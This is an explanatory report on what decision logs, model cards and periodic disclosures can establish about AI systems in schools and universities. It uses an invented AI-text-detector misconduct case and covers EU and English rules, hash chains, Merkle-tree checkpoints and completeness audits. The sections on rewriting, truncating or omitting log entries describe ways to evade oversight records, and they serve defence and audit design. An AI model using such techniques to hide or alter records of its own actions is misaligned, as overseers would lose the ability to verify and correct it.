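# Audit logs, model cards and recurring disclosures for AI systems in schools and universities: what they can and cannot establish

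## Decision logs, model cards and recurring disclosures: what they are and who must keep them

Schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to mark essays, flag suspected cheating, watch examinations, predict who will drop out, sort applicants, and monitor and tutor pupils. When such a system makes a mistake, an individual student can receive a lower mark, face an accusation or be refused a place. Three kinds of record exist to help people check how these systems behave.

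A decision log, or audit log, is an automatic, time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, and of what people did with the output. A model card is a structured document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it, how it performed and where it fails. A recurring disclosure is a report on a system's use and performance that an organisation publishes, or sends to the people concerned, at set intervals.

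The organisation that makes or sells the system (the supplier) normally writes the model card. The supplier and the school, district or university that uses the system (the deployer) often hold different parts of the log, and either can issue the disclosure. It matters who writes a record because the writer is often the party whose conduct is in question.

### Uses that affect a student's standing

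Grading tools assign a mark or draft feedback. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, which cover England, put automated marking in the same category as "detailed performance analytics". Younger children also encounter such tools. Keierleber's December 2026 article *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes a New York City fourth grader whose classroom was replacing physical books with AI reading assessments.

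AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model, a program that generates text, wrote a piece of work. Exam proctoring software monitors a candidate's webcam and screen and flags moments that look suspicious. Dropout prediction systems turn attendance, marks and activity on a learning platform into a risk score that staff use to decide whom to contact. Admissions systems screen or rank applicants. Monitoring software scans what pupils type or search for on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of danger.

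These uses overlap. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?* (2025), Sal Khan, founder of the non-profit Khan Academy, described a service that records a student's face and screen during an assessment so that universities can trust the result. One young woman had relied on Khan Academy for her schooling, first in Kabul and then as a refugee in Pakistan. She used the service to show the Massachusetts Institute of Technology what she knew, and the university admitted her.

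Tutoring seems the mildest use, though a tutor that reports to teachers also shapes what they think of a pupil. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, holds written conversations with students, which software can store in full. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported that in a large study of Khan Academy's mathematics programme, students with access to Khanmigo did no better than students who had the practice exercises alone. Nobody could have learned this by reading the stored conversations one at a time, because finding it required a comparison with students who lacked the tutor.

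### Accountability and the bodies that can demand it

Political scientists use "accountable" to describe a relation between two parties, a stricter sense than "open", which is how people often use the word. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies their definition to AI, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's historical example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let the barons elect twenty-five of their number as a forum. Any four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of force.

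Kun describes accountability as a process in which someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation, a responsible party answers, the two sides debate, the forum judges and sanctions, and the developers update the system. Kun observes that writers on AI concentrate on the request and the answer and often leave out the debate. Kun also considers the sanction essential: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Logs, model cards and disclosures all belong to the stage at which somebody answers a request for information, so a university could keep all of them impeccably without being accountable to anyone.

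Several bodies can act as the forum in education. In a university, a misconduct panel usually hears the accusation and an appeals committee reviews the panel's decision. Outside the institution, the forum may be an ombudsman (in England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator), a data protection authority or a court. In a school, parents can complain to the head teacher and then to the governors or the elected school board. None of these bodies exists to examine software, and they have different powers. A court can award damages, while an appeals committee can often only send a case back.

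A misconduct hearing also requires the student to explain, with the detector's output used as evidence against them. The detector itself is scrutinised only if the panel or a later body questions the lecturer who relied on the flag, the university that bought the product and chose its settings, or the supplier. The supplier seldom attends, and is normally accountable to the university through a contract rather than to the student.

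### A flagged essay

The following case is invented, figures included. A second-year history student uploads an essay of 1,812 words to a university's submission portal on the evening of 13 October 2026. The portal passes it to an AI-text detector that the university licenses from a supplier, and the detector returns a score of 0.87. The university has set the system to flag scores of 0.80 or above, so the essay appears in the lecturer's list with a warning beside it. Two days later the lecturer opens the report and refers the essay to a misconduct panel. The student denies using a language model.

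The 0.87 is a confidence score, a number that a system produces with an output as a measure of confidence in it. It means an 87 per cent chance that a machine wrote the essay only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its outputs turn out to be right. Among many essays scoring about 0.87, a machine would have to have written about 87 in every 100. A detector can rank essays sensibly by suspicion without being well calibrated. Even with an accurate error rate, the probability that a particular student cheated also depends on how many students cheat.

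The threshold is the score at which the system or the institution acts, and here the university set it at 0.80. With a lower threshold, a university catches more machine-written essays but also accuses more honest students, so choosing one means deciding which mistake it would rather make.

The decision boundary divides all the essays anyone could submit into those the system flags and those it passes. If *s*(*x*) is the score the detector gives an essay *x*, and *t* is the threshold, the system flags *x* whenever *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The threshold is one number on a settings page, but nobody can print the boundary, because there are far too many possible essays to list. An investigator can only test it near the student's essay, by changing a sentence, scoring the essay again and checking whether the score drops below 0.80.

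The university can move the boundary by changing *t*, and so can the supplier by releasing a new version of the detector, which changes *s* while the settings page still shows 0.80. An entry that gives the threshold without the version therefore does not show which rule the system applied to the essay.

### What each record contains

In the constructed case, a good log entry would look like this.

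| Field | Content | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 October 2026, 21:43:07 | Detector's server |
| Input | Fingerprint of the essay file; 1,812 words | Detector's server |
| Version | Detector 4.2 | Detector's server |
| Setting | Threshold 0.80 | University administrator, through the settings page |
| Output | Score 0.87; flag raised | Detector's server |
| Human action | Lecturer's account opened the report on 15 October at 09:20 and referred the essay at 09:26 | Submission portal |

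The fingerprint is a short string that software computes from the file, and it changes if the file changes. The panel can use it to confirm that the essay it is reviewing is the one the detector scored. To let anyone run the detector again, the university must also keep the essay itself, which has consequences for student privacy.

The last column matters as much as the others. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a paper on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about such a system can't be checked until it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "Our detector is used responsibly" doesn't meet this test, but "In the autumn term, a lecturer opened the detector's report before every referral" can be checked against the portal's entries. It helps that the portal wrote those entries,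 rather than the detector. The portal's list of submissions is also an independent record, meaning one written by a party or system other than the one under examination. Cryptographic chaining can expose later changes to a log, but an investigator needs an independent record to find events that were never logged.

Even a perfect log entry supports only a narrow statement about people. In Zhao's worked case, a firm's system sends an email after someone clicks a confirmation. The log shows a confirmation under that user's account, but not what the user understood or intended. Similarly, the lecturer could have spent the six minutes reading the essay carefully or doing something else.

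The supplier's engineers and the university's administrators can usually read the log, and the lecturer sees a summary, but the student normally sees neither. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a student who knows to ask can use data protection law to request their personal data, which may include the score.

The model card describes the detector in general and contains nothing about this essay. The supplier's card for version 4.2 might run to two pages. It would give the intended use (drawing a teacher's attention to an essay, never proving misconduct) and the test set, say 5,000 student essays and 5,000 texts from language models. It would also give the results: at a threshold of 0.80, the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the student essays (its false positive rate) and correctly flagged 85 per cent of the machine-written texts. The limitations might list unreliable scores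 on texts below 300 words and on writing in a second language. The supplier decides who gets the card. Some publish it, and others provide it during procurement.

A model card can describe the model accurately without describing the whole system used on a student. If the supplier tested the model at a threshold of 0.90 and the university chose 0.80, the published error rate is for a different threshold from the one in use. Zhao points to this gap in current guidance. A 2026 draft on documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. The system includes the threshold, the wording of the warning that lecturers see and the university's rule on referrals, and there may be no record of these unless the university writes them down.

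A recurring disclosure gives totals for many decisions. At the end of term, the invented university might report that the detector scored 20,000 essays and flagged 640, that lecturers referred 210 of those to panels, that panels upheld 96 cases, and that 5 of 14 appeals succeeded. The university writes this report for its senate, its students or the public, partly from the supplier's figures. Comparing reports from several terms can reveal a jump in flags after a software update, which no single log entry would show. However often the university reports, the 96 upheld cases are panel decisions, and if the panels relied on the detector's score, those cases are weak evidence that the detector was right.

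### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main record-keeping duties to uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four such uses in education: determining admission or access to an institution, or assigning people to one; evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning; assessing the level of education a person should receive or can reach; and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

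The list clearly covers automated grading, admissions and exam proctoring, but it covers the detector in the constructed case less clearly. An essay that a student writes at home over two weeks is hard to call a test, so a supplier could argue that the clause on prohibited behaviour during tests leaves detectors out. A student's lawyer might reply that a flag which can reduce a mark to zero is part of evaluating learning outcomes. Dropout prediction is open to a similar dispute. Suppliers can also claim an exemption for systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals.

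For systems on the list, Article 12 requires the technical means for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and as Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A supplier could store the score but not the threshold and still arguably comply.

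Article 13 obliges suppliers to provide instructions for use, the Act's nearest equivalent to a model card. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, foreseeable circumstances that create risk, the means of human oversight and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the logs. The instructions go to the deployer, and students have no automatic right to see them. However, deployers must tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them, and under Article 86 anyone significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. None of these articles obliges a university to publish performance figures periodically.

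Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for education. If the duty had applied in the constructed case, a university that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the 13 October entry in mid-April, before the board of examiners met in June. Because the period must suit the system's purpose, a student has some grounds to argue that the logs should be kept until after the appeals process ends.

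None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that the final text had appeared in the Official Journal and was in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields whose duties the amended Article 113 postpones. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the proposal was adopted, noted that the timetable changes did not alter the content of the obligations. It also gave a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems that public authorities use, which could matter to state schools and public universities with older software. Suppliers of tutoring chatbots have less time, because the Omnibus did not defer the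 transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

England relies on guidance, the Department for Education's product safety standards, which were first published in January 2025 and revised on 19 January 2026. They are written mainly for suppliers and describe what products "should" do. Learner-facing products should record prompts and responses, analyse performance metrics, and alert a local supervisor when a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful content. They should also report trends in these attempts in a way that non-expert staff can understand. Teachers should receive figures on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, which the department calls "cognitive offloading". The guidance rarely recommends logging staff decisions,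 but if a teacher overrides a limit on usage time, the product should record the teacher's reason.

The department thus asks for a log and recurring reports mainly for tutors and chatbots. Its monitoring standard applies to learner-facing products and names four categories as examples, and automated marking is not one of them. A detector that only lecturers see would probably fall outside the standard as well. Its supplier would still have to meet the governance standard, which covers teacher-facing products and calls for a risk assessment, a formal complaints mechanism and published policies on safety decisions. The department also wants suppliers to state a product's purpose and intended learners and to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", but the passage on stated purpose does not mention error rates or thresholds. Some of what the standards mean in practice is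 still being worked out. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, from researchers working with the department, invited people to send in imagined products and interactions to illustrate the standards.

In the United States, contracts have begun to serve part of this purpose. Keierleber describes a contract rider that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, unveiled in September 2026 and that Microsoft and later Anthropic accepted. It bars the use of student data to train AI models, requires notice of a data breach within 72 hours, and lets a school end the agreement and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. This gives the district a sanction in Kun's sense. A Microsoft executive told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest. One of the New York parents campaigning against classroom AI called the standards "a giant nothingburger". By then, parents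 like her had obtained a blunter measure from their own forum, a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI tools in the city's elementary and middle schools.

### Whether openness is enough

Supporters of AI in education can fairly compare it with existing teaching and marking, most of which leaves hardly any record. Khan said on PBS that much of the anger about political bias in schools rests on hearsay about what happens in some classroom, whereas anyone who suspects Khanmigo of bias can try it and show others the result. Khan Academy would then adjust the tutor if it agreed. In his book *Brave New Words*, Khan answers some worries about AI by noting that existing methods, including college admissions, have the same faults.

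The argument about tutoring also applies strongly to grading, because people can audit an AI marking system in ways that they often cannot audit a teacher. An auditor can give the system 500 essays, change only the students' names and compare the marks. A human marker would notice, get tired or remember the essays. An appeals committee may also be able to look up the system's threshold, which it cannot do for a lecturer.

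It depends, however, on access. Khanmigo is an easy case because the public can use it, but neither the accused student nor a journalist can run version 4.2 of the detector with the university's settings. Speaking to Carlson (2025) in *A Conversation with Sal Khan*, Khan called detectors "snake oil" and said they had false positive rates of 40 to 50 per cent, but he cited no source. He would prefer software that shows the teacher how a student's draft developed.

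In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford trace the belief that observing a system gives people the knowledge they need to hold it to account, and they list ten ways in which this belief fails. Disclosure changes nothing if those it exposes have no reason to fear exposure. An organisation can bury the important page under thousands of others. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information. In the constructed case, a second-year student with a hearing next week would have to do this. Systems also change, so even complete code and training data would show how a system worked at only one moment.

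Their deeper objection is that an algorithmic system consists of people, rules and institutions as well as code, so they recommend looking across the system instead of inside it. For the flagged essay, that would mean asking who chose the 0.80 threshold, what lecturers believe a flag means, how many referrals a panel hears in an afternoon, and whether anyone has ever won an appeal. A log and a termly report can help answer some of these questions, but the detector's source code would not help answer any of them.

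Ananny and Crawford also use the scholar David Heald's distinction between transparency upwards, in which superiors observe subordinates, and transparency downwards, in which the governed observe those who govern them. Much of what is offered as transparency in education technology runs upwards. Khan told Carlson that the head of a mathematics department in Newark, New Jersey, can follow each student's engagement on a dashboard in real time. Under the English standards, staff likewise receive a great deal of information about pupils. Such records help schools observe students, but a student contesting a decision needs transparency downwards.

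The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Khan describes how easily people can obtain evidence about a machine, while Ananny and Crawford ask what has to be in place before evidence has any effect. They disagree about which is scarcer, the evidence or the conditions for using it, and in a university that could vary between committees. *Transparent to whom?* offers a practical test when it argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. Three historians on a misconduct panel may receive the complete log entry for the essay, with its score, version and threshold. If none of them knows to ask whether the supplier measured its error rate at the 0.80 threshold, the entry will probably count against the student because it looks precise.

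## What a decision log can prove in principle

Before the misconduct panel can weigh the score of 0.87, it needs to know that the log entry is the one the detector's server wrote on 13 October. The supplier and the university keep the log, and by the time of a hearing either may have reason to want the entry changed. Computer science research from long before universities bought AI-text detectors shows which alterations an outsider can detect, and why some events cannot be detected however strong the cryptography is.

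### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprint in the essay's log entry is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound function nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of handing someone the hash of a very large file on a piece of paper. The recipient can later download the file from any source and compute its hash to check that it is the right one, and the sender can't substitute a different file. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice of hash function in 1995, but researchers had broken it by 2017. Cox expects its common replacement, SHA-256, to fail eventually too, so a university that keeps logs for many years needs a plan for changing functions.

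A hash chain extends this protection to a growing list. Each time the detector's server writes an entry, it joins the entry to the previous hash and hashes the result:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one. The table shows four invented entries from the evening of 13 October, all from version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.80. The hashes are also invented and are much shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

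| *i* | Entry *e*(*i*) | Hash *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:39:55, essay 5107, score 0.12, no flag | 7c1e |
| 2 | 21:43:07, essay 5108 (the history student's), score 0.87, flag | b04a |
| 3 | 21:44:30, essay 5109, score 0.34, no flag | 29d3 |
| 4 | 21:47:02, essay 5110, score 0.91, flag | e86f |

Suppose someone changes the score in entry 2 to 0.97 to strengthen the case against the student. A checker who recomputes the chain hashes the altered entry together with 7c1e and gets a result other than b04a. The person who changed the score can replace b04a with the new hash, but then entry 3 fails the check because the server computed 29d3 from b04a. Deleting entry 2, inserting an entry after it or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain. The checker learns where the stored hashes stop matching, but not who made the change or what the original entry was.

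### What a chain misses

But the editor can also recompute the hashes for entries 2, 3 and 4, which takes a fraction of a second and produces a consistent chain in which the student scored 0.97. A checker who never saw the original ending, e86f, has nothing to compare the new one with. Digital signatures don't solve this, because here the party rewriting the log holds the secret key needed to compute them.

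Someone can also delete entries from the end of the log. Without entry 4, the first three entries still verify. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes this truncation attack on an influential design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. In that design, the logging machine replaces its secret key after every entry, using a one-way function, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete the latest entries, which are the most likely to record the break-in, because the server that checks the log has no record of how many there should be.

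Ma and Tsudik's remedy merges the signatures into one running signature, from which nobody can remove any one entry's contribution. They assume that the machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. That assumption fits a hacked server, but a supplier suspected of doctoring its own log has had access to every key since the first entry and can rewrite the log from the beginning. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an auditor who replays a hash chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. This is true only if the auditor already knows the log's length or final hash.

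If the system never records an event, the log has no broken link to reveal the omission. This can happen without dishonesty. If software returns a score first and saves the entry a moment later, a crash in between loses the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much closing this gap slows a prototype that logs the decisions of a simple rule-checker. When the prototype answered before the entry was safely on disk, it handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for the disk cut this to about 242 a second and raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. At the slower rate, the invented university could still log a term's 20,000 essays in under a minute and a half, though a large AI company might object to the slowdown.

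A false entry also passes every check if it was false from the start. The server may record version 4.2 when version 4.1 ran, or its clock may be wrong. Beshane's prototype does not authenticate the model's identity, the user's identity or the time. It preserves what other software reported about them, and it can't prove that a model ran at all. In Britain's Post Office Horizon case, courts convicted people based on shortfalls that faulty accounting software had recorded. Similarly, if a grading system logs a written reason for each mark, that reason may not be what produced the mark.

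A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if the system recorded every event it should have. Suppliers sometimes advertise "immutable" logs, but these are usually tamper-evident, which means people can still change the entries but a checker can detect the changes. Tamper evidence helps verify integrity but not completeness, because a log with unaltered entries can still be missing half the relevant events.

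### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

Someone other than the log's keeper can detect rewriting and truncation by holding a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the whole log at one moment. In a hash chain, the latest hash can serve as the checkpoint. If the detector's server sends its latest hash to the students' union every midnight, anyone who later rewrites the entries of 13 October will produce a chain that doesn't match the hash the union holds. The student's entry was made at 21:43, so the supplier has a little over two hours to alter it unnoticed. More frequent checkpoints shorten that window.

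Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that nobody can detect tampering if nobody examines the log, so a students' union gains nothing from midnight emails it never opens. They assume that the log's keeper is entirely untrustworthy, which suits a dispute between a student and an institution better than Ma and Tsudik's assumption does. In their scheme, the keeper issues a signed checkpoint after every event, whoever submitted the event immediately passes the checkpoint to auditors, and the auditors demand proof that each new checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones. At least one auditor has to be honest.

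The keeper might also maintain two logs, showing one to the university and the other to the student's lawyer. Each log would be internally consistent, but the university and the lawyer would find the difference as soon as they compared checkpoints. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a server which shows someone a false log has to keep showing that person the false version forever, which makes eventual discovery more likely. Students could also hold signed receipts. Beshane's prototype returns one for each decision, and the holder can challenge the operator to produce the matching entry.

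With a simple chain, a student who wants to check entry 2 against the union's checkpoint needs every later entry, including other students' scores. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries individually and combining their hashes in pairs. The server hashes each of the four entries to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* with *b* to get *p*, *c* with *d* to get *q*, and *p* with *q* to get the top hash, which serves as the checkpoint. The student can compute *b* from entry 2. If the supplier provides *a* and *q*, the student can compute *p* and then the top hash, and check whether it matches the union's copy.

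That proof took two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so 16 entries need four and about a million need 20. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison on a log of 80 million events, a hash chain could need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. A similar calculation shows that a newer log begins with an older one. In Cox's example, someone who remembers the top hash of a seven-entry log needs six hashes to confirm that a thirteen-entry log starts with the same seven entries. Google's Chrome browser already relies on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites.

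A hash keeps a log entry private only if the entry is hard to guess, and an entry with a known time, an essay number and a two-digit score is easy to guess. The student could try every possible score for essay 5107 until one produced *a*. Universities could prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

### Write-once storage and the messages it never received

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, have worked under storage rules like these for years. According to *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, firms that kept electronic records once had to use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Since January 2023 they have been able to use instead a system that records every change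 and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original record. An executive or an outside company must also promise in writing to give regulators access. As Crosby and Wallach noted in their conference slides, the security of write-once hardware depends on the equipment working correctly. Cryptographic proofs try to avoid this weakness.

Whichever storage system a broker-dealer chooses, it must automatically verify that records are complete, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). But the system can check only the records that reach it, and many never did. In 2024 sixteen firms agreed to pay more than $81 million because employees, including senior managers, had discussed business in texts on their own phones. Financial Advisor reported that the firms had failed to preserve the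 substantial majority of these messages, and that the SEC believed some had probably deprived it of evidence in investigations. In January 2025 twelve more firms agreed to pay $63.1 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts total penalties since 2022 at over $1.1 billion.

Misconduct referrals can also bypass the log. A lecturer can paste an essay into a free detector on a personal laptop, or settle a case with a colleague by text, and the university's log will still pass verification. Nobody can test whether a log is complete until somebody has specified which events belong in it, and the financial rules show how hard that is. Broker-dealers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase that regulators have left undefined since 1961. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had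 scheduled for October a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao turns that point into a method that requires whoever makes a claim to fix its terms before anyone reads the records. These terms are the policy version, scope, records and writers that the claim names, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If the rule isn't fixed beforehand, a university can look at its logs and then choose a meaning of "reviewed" that they satisfy. The records must also be obtainable. Financial auditors similarly accept a job only if they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence.

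The method allows three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the period. A claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

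Suppose a university's history department claims that "a lecturer reviewed every flag before it went to the misconduct office", which registers cases and convenes the panels. Suppose also that version 3 of the university's procedure requires a lecturer to open the detector's full report before referring an essay. No system records reviewing, so the claim has to be narrowed to a step that is recorded, which is opening the report. The narrower claim covers every essay by a history student that the detector flagged and the office received in October 2026. The central IT service runs the submission portal, which logs report openings and referrals, and the office keeps its own case register. The department controls neither record.

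The portal's log alone cannot support the claim. Zhao proves this type of result by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, eleven flagged essays reached the office in October, all through the portal and all after a lecturer had opened the report. In the second, a programme director also emailed a twelfth flagged essay to the office without opening anything. The portal's log is identical in both worlds, so any rule that uses only that log must give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

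Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the portal computes them from its entries, which are the same in both worlds. The integrity of a log therefore doesn't establish that it is complete, and experiments comparing logs kept inside and outside a system also support this conclusion. An independent record can distinguish the two worlds, because the office's register would list eleven cases in one and twelve in the other.

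Zhao takes one claim through several states of evidence. The table does the same for the department's claim, with invented records.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The portal's settings require lecturers to tick a box saying they have read the report | Whole claim undecidable | Settings do not record referrals |
| The history student's essay: report opened on 15 October at 09:20, referral at 09:26, matching register entry | This referral complied | Portal and register agree |
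| Another essay reached the office on 20 October at 11:05 with the box ticked, but the portal's complete log has the first opening at 14:30 | Whole claim contradicted | One confirmed breach is enough |
| A third essay went to the office on 22 October, and IT staff have lost that day's record of openings | This case undecidable | The lost record may have contained the opening |
| The register lists a case with no matching referral in the portal, although the portal's hash chain verifies | This case undecidable | The register does not show whether a detector flag prompted it |

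An auditor should compare the two records in both directions. Checking the register's cases against the portal's log reveals cases that the log missed, and checking the log against the register reveals logged referrals that never arrived. A single late opening disproves the claim, but supporting it requires matching every case in the register to an earlier opening.

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writers are accurate and outside the control of whoever is making the claim. That is fairly safe to assume when a history department makes the claim, but much less safe when the university does, because the university runs both the IT service and the misconduct office. Comparing their records would still catch accidents and departmental shortcuts, but a student's adviser could reasonably ask for outside evidence, such as the emails students received when the office opened their cases.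 Zhao has not tested the method on real records, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. In a misconduct hearing, there is a good argument that the university should, since the student could not have preserved the portal's log.

### Categories, relations and questions about groups

Even a complete log may lack the facts that a legal question depends on. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene before a system acted. Janssen argues that a record can establish such a finding only if it includes both the legally relevant category of each event and the relation between events that the finding depends on, such as which information came from where or whether someone's authority was valid at the time.

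A bare log might show that user 4471 opened document 5108 at 09:20 and sent it at 09:26. To conclude that a lecturer could have stopped the referral, the panel needs to know that user 4471 was a lecturer on the module, that the document was a detector report and that "sent" meant a referral. It also needs to know whether the lecturer had the authority and the time to dismiss the flag. If the portal automatically forwarded any flag not dismissed within two days, the lecturer's opportunity would have ended at 21:43 on 15 October, and a log of clicks would not show that deadline.

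Janssen uses an example of two AI agents at one firm to show why the relations between actions matter. One agent is allowed to read confidential deal documents, and the other is allowed to message the trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk, and a list of separate permitted actions cannot show whether it did. A university would face the same problem if it needed to show that notes from its disability service had never reached an automated marking system.

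The criterion is close to common sense, since nobody can read a fact from a record that doesn't contain it, and Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if real logs already included these categories and relations. Janssen has designed but not yet run an experiment to find out, in which one expert panel would get bare logs, another logs with relations, and a third logs with both relations and legal categories. For now the criterion is most useful as a checklist for a university deciding what to log. A record that meets it can still be false, and Janssen describes what it provides as "legibility, not truthfulness".

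Janssen excludes fairness because the criterion covers findings about specific events, and fairness is a property of many decisions. No single log entry could show that the detector wrongly flags second-language writers more often than others. A complete log would help an investigator check this by listing every score and flag. The investigator would also need to know which students write in a second language and which flagged students wrote their own essays, and a detector's log contains neither.

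As Janssen reads the EU's AI Act, a bare list of events could satisfy part of the logging duty yet provide no evidence that anyone could oversee the system and intervene. Article 14 separately requires that ability for high-risk systems.

### Recording approvals beside technical events

Many disputes about a detector start with the version and threshold someone chose before it scored any essay. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording those choices in the same tamper-evident log as the technical events. Their design has software that reports events as they happen, a store that only accepts additions, and tools for auditors to search and verify the records. People add three kinds of entry: approvals, waivers of a normal requirement, and formal statements, for example that testing is complete. An approval or waiver names the person responsible, the reason, the model or deployment it covers,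 any conditions and the supporting documents. Shared identifiers link these entries to the technical ones.

In the invented university, such a log might show that the head of assessment approved version 4.2 for the humanities on 10 September and waived a test on second-language writing until January. It might also show that an administrator lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on 21 September, with no approval attached. The design allows stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as requiring an approval before any deployment, and a university could extend that rule to threshold changes. The supplier can keep its own log closed to the university and publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, with the version number and a hash, so that an auditor can connect the two logs.

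Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that developers can add such logging with little effort. They have not studied it in use. They also warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of staff. A record of how many minutes each lecturer spends on a report could be used that way.

The paper also states that an audit trail establishes the sequence of events but not their causes. Suppose the number of flags rises by half in the fortnight after 21 September. The log shows that the threshold fell first, but the rise may also be due to the first essay deadlines or to more students using language models. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could learn from the audit trail which version was running and who had authorised it, but they would still have to analyse the records and interview staff to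 learn why the customer received that advice.

Anyone with the logged scores can work out exactly how many essays the detector flagged only because the administrator lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, by counting the essays that scored between the two. The history student's essay, at 0.87, is one of them. The effect of a new detector version is harder to isolate, because someone would have to score the same essays again with the old version.

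### The facts a log can settle

A well-kept log with outside checkpoints can settle several facts that people would otherwise argue about from memory. It can show which version scored the essay, as long as the server's label is reliable. A hash of the model file is better evidence than a version number typed into a settings page. The log can also show the threshold in force at 21:43 on 13 October and whether anyone changed it before the hearing.

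The entry's timestamp comes from the server's clock, but a checkpoint can establish the latest time when the supplier could have written the entry. If the students' union received a checkpoint at midnight that covers the entry, the supplier must have written it by then, whatever the clock showed. The checkpoint doesn't establish the earliest time. For that, the panel would need something like the portal's own record of the upload.

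The log can also show who approved a setting, or at least whose account was used. If the record of approvals is complete and has none for the 0.80 threshold, the panel can conclude that the university never approved it. If the record is incomplete, the panel knows only that nobody has produced an approval, and it should ask the administrator.

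## What a published error rate and threshold say about one student

Suppose the misconduct panel accepts the log's record that version 4.2 of the detector gave the history student's essay a score of 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. The panel still has to judge how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay. The 1 per cent false positive rate in the supplier's model card is the share of human-written essays that the detector wrongly flags, so it does not make the flag 99 per cent certain to be right. The chance that the flag is right also depends on what share of the essays checked were machine-written, which the supplier does not know.

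### From an error rate to a flagged essay

The supplier calculates the false positive rate from essays it already knows students wrote. The panel, however, starts with a flagged essay and needs to work out whether the student wrote it. For that, it also needs the catch rate (the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags) and the base rate (the share of all submitted essays that are AI-written).

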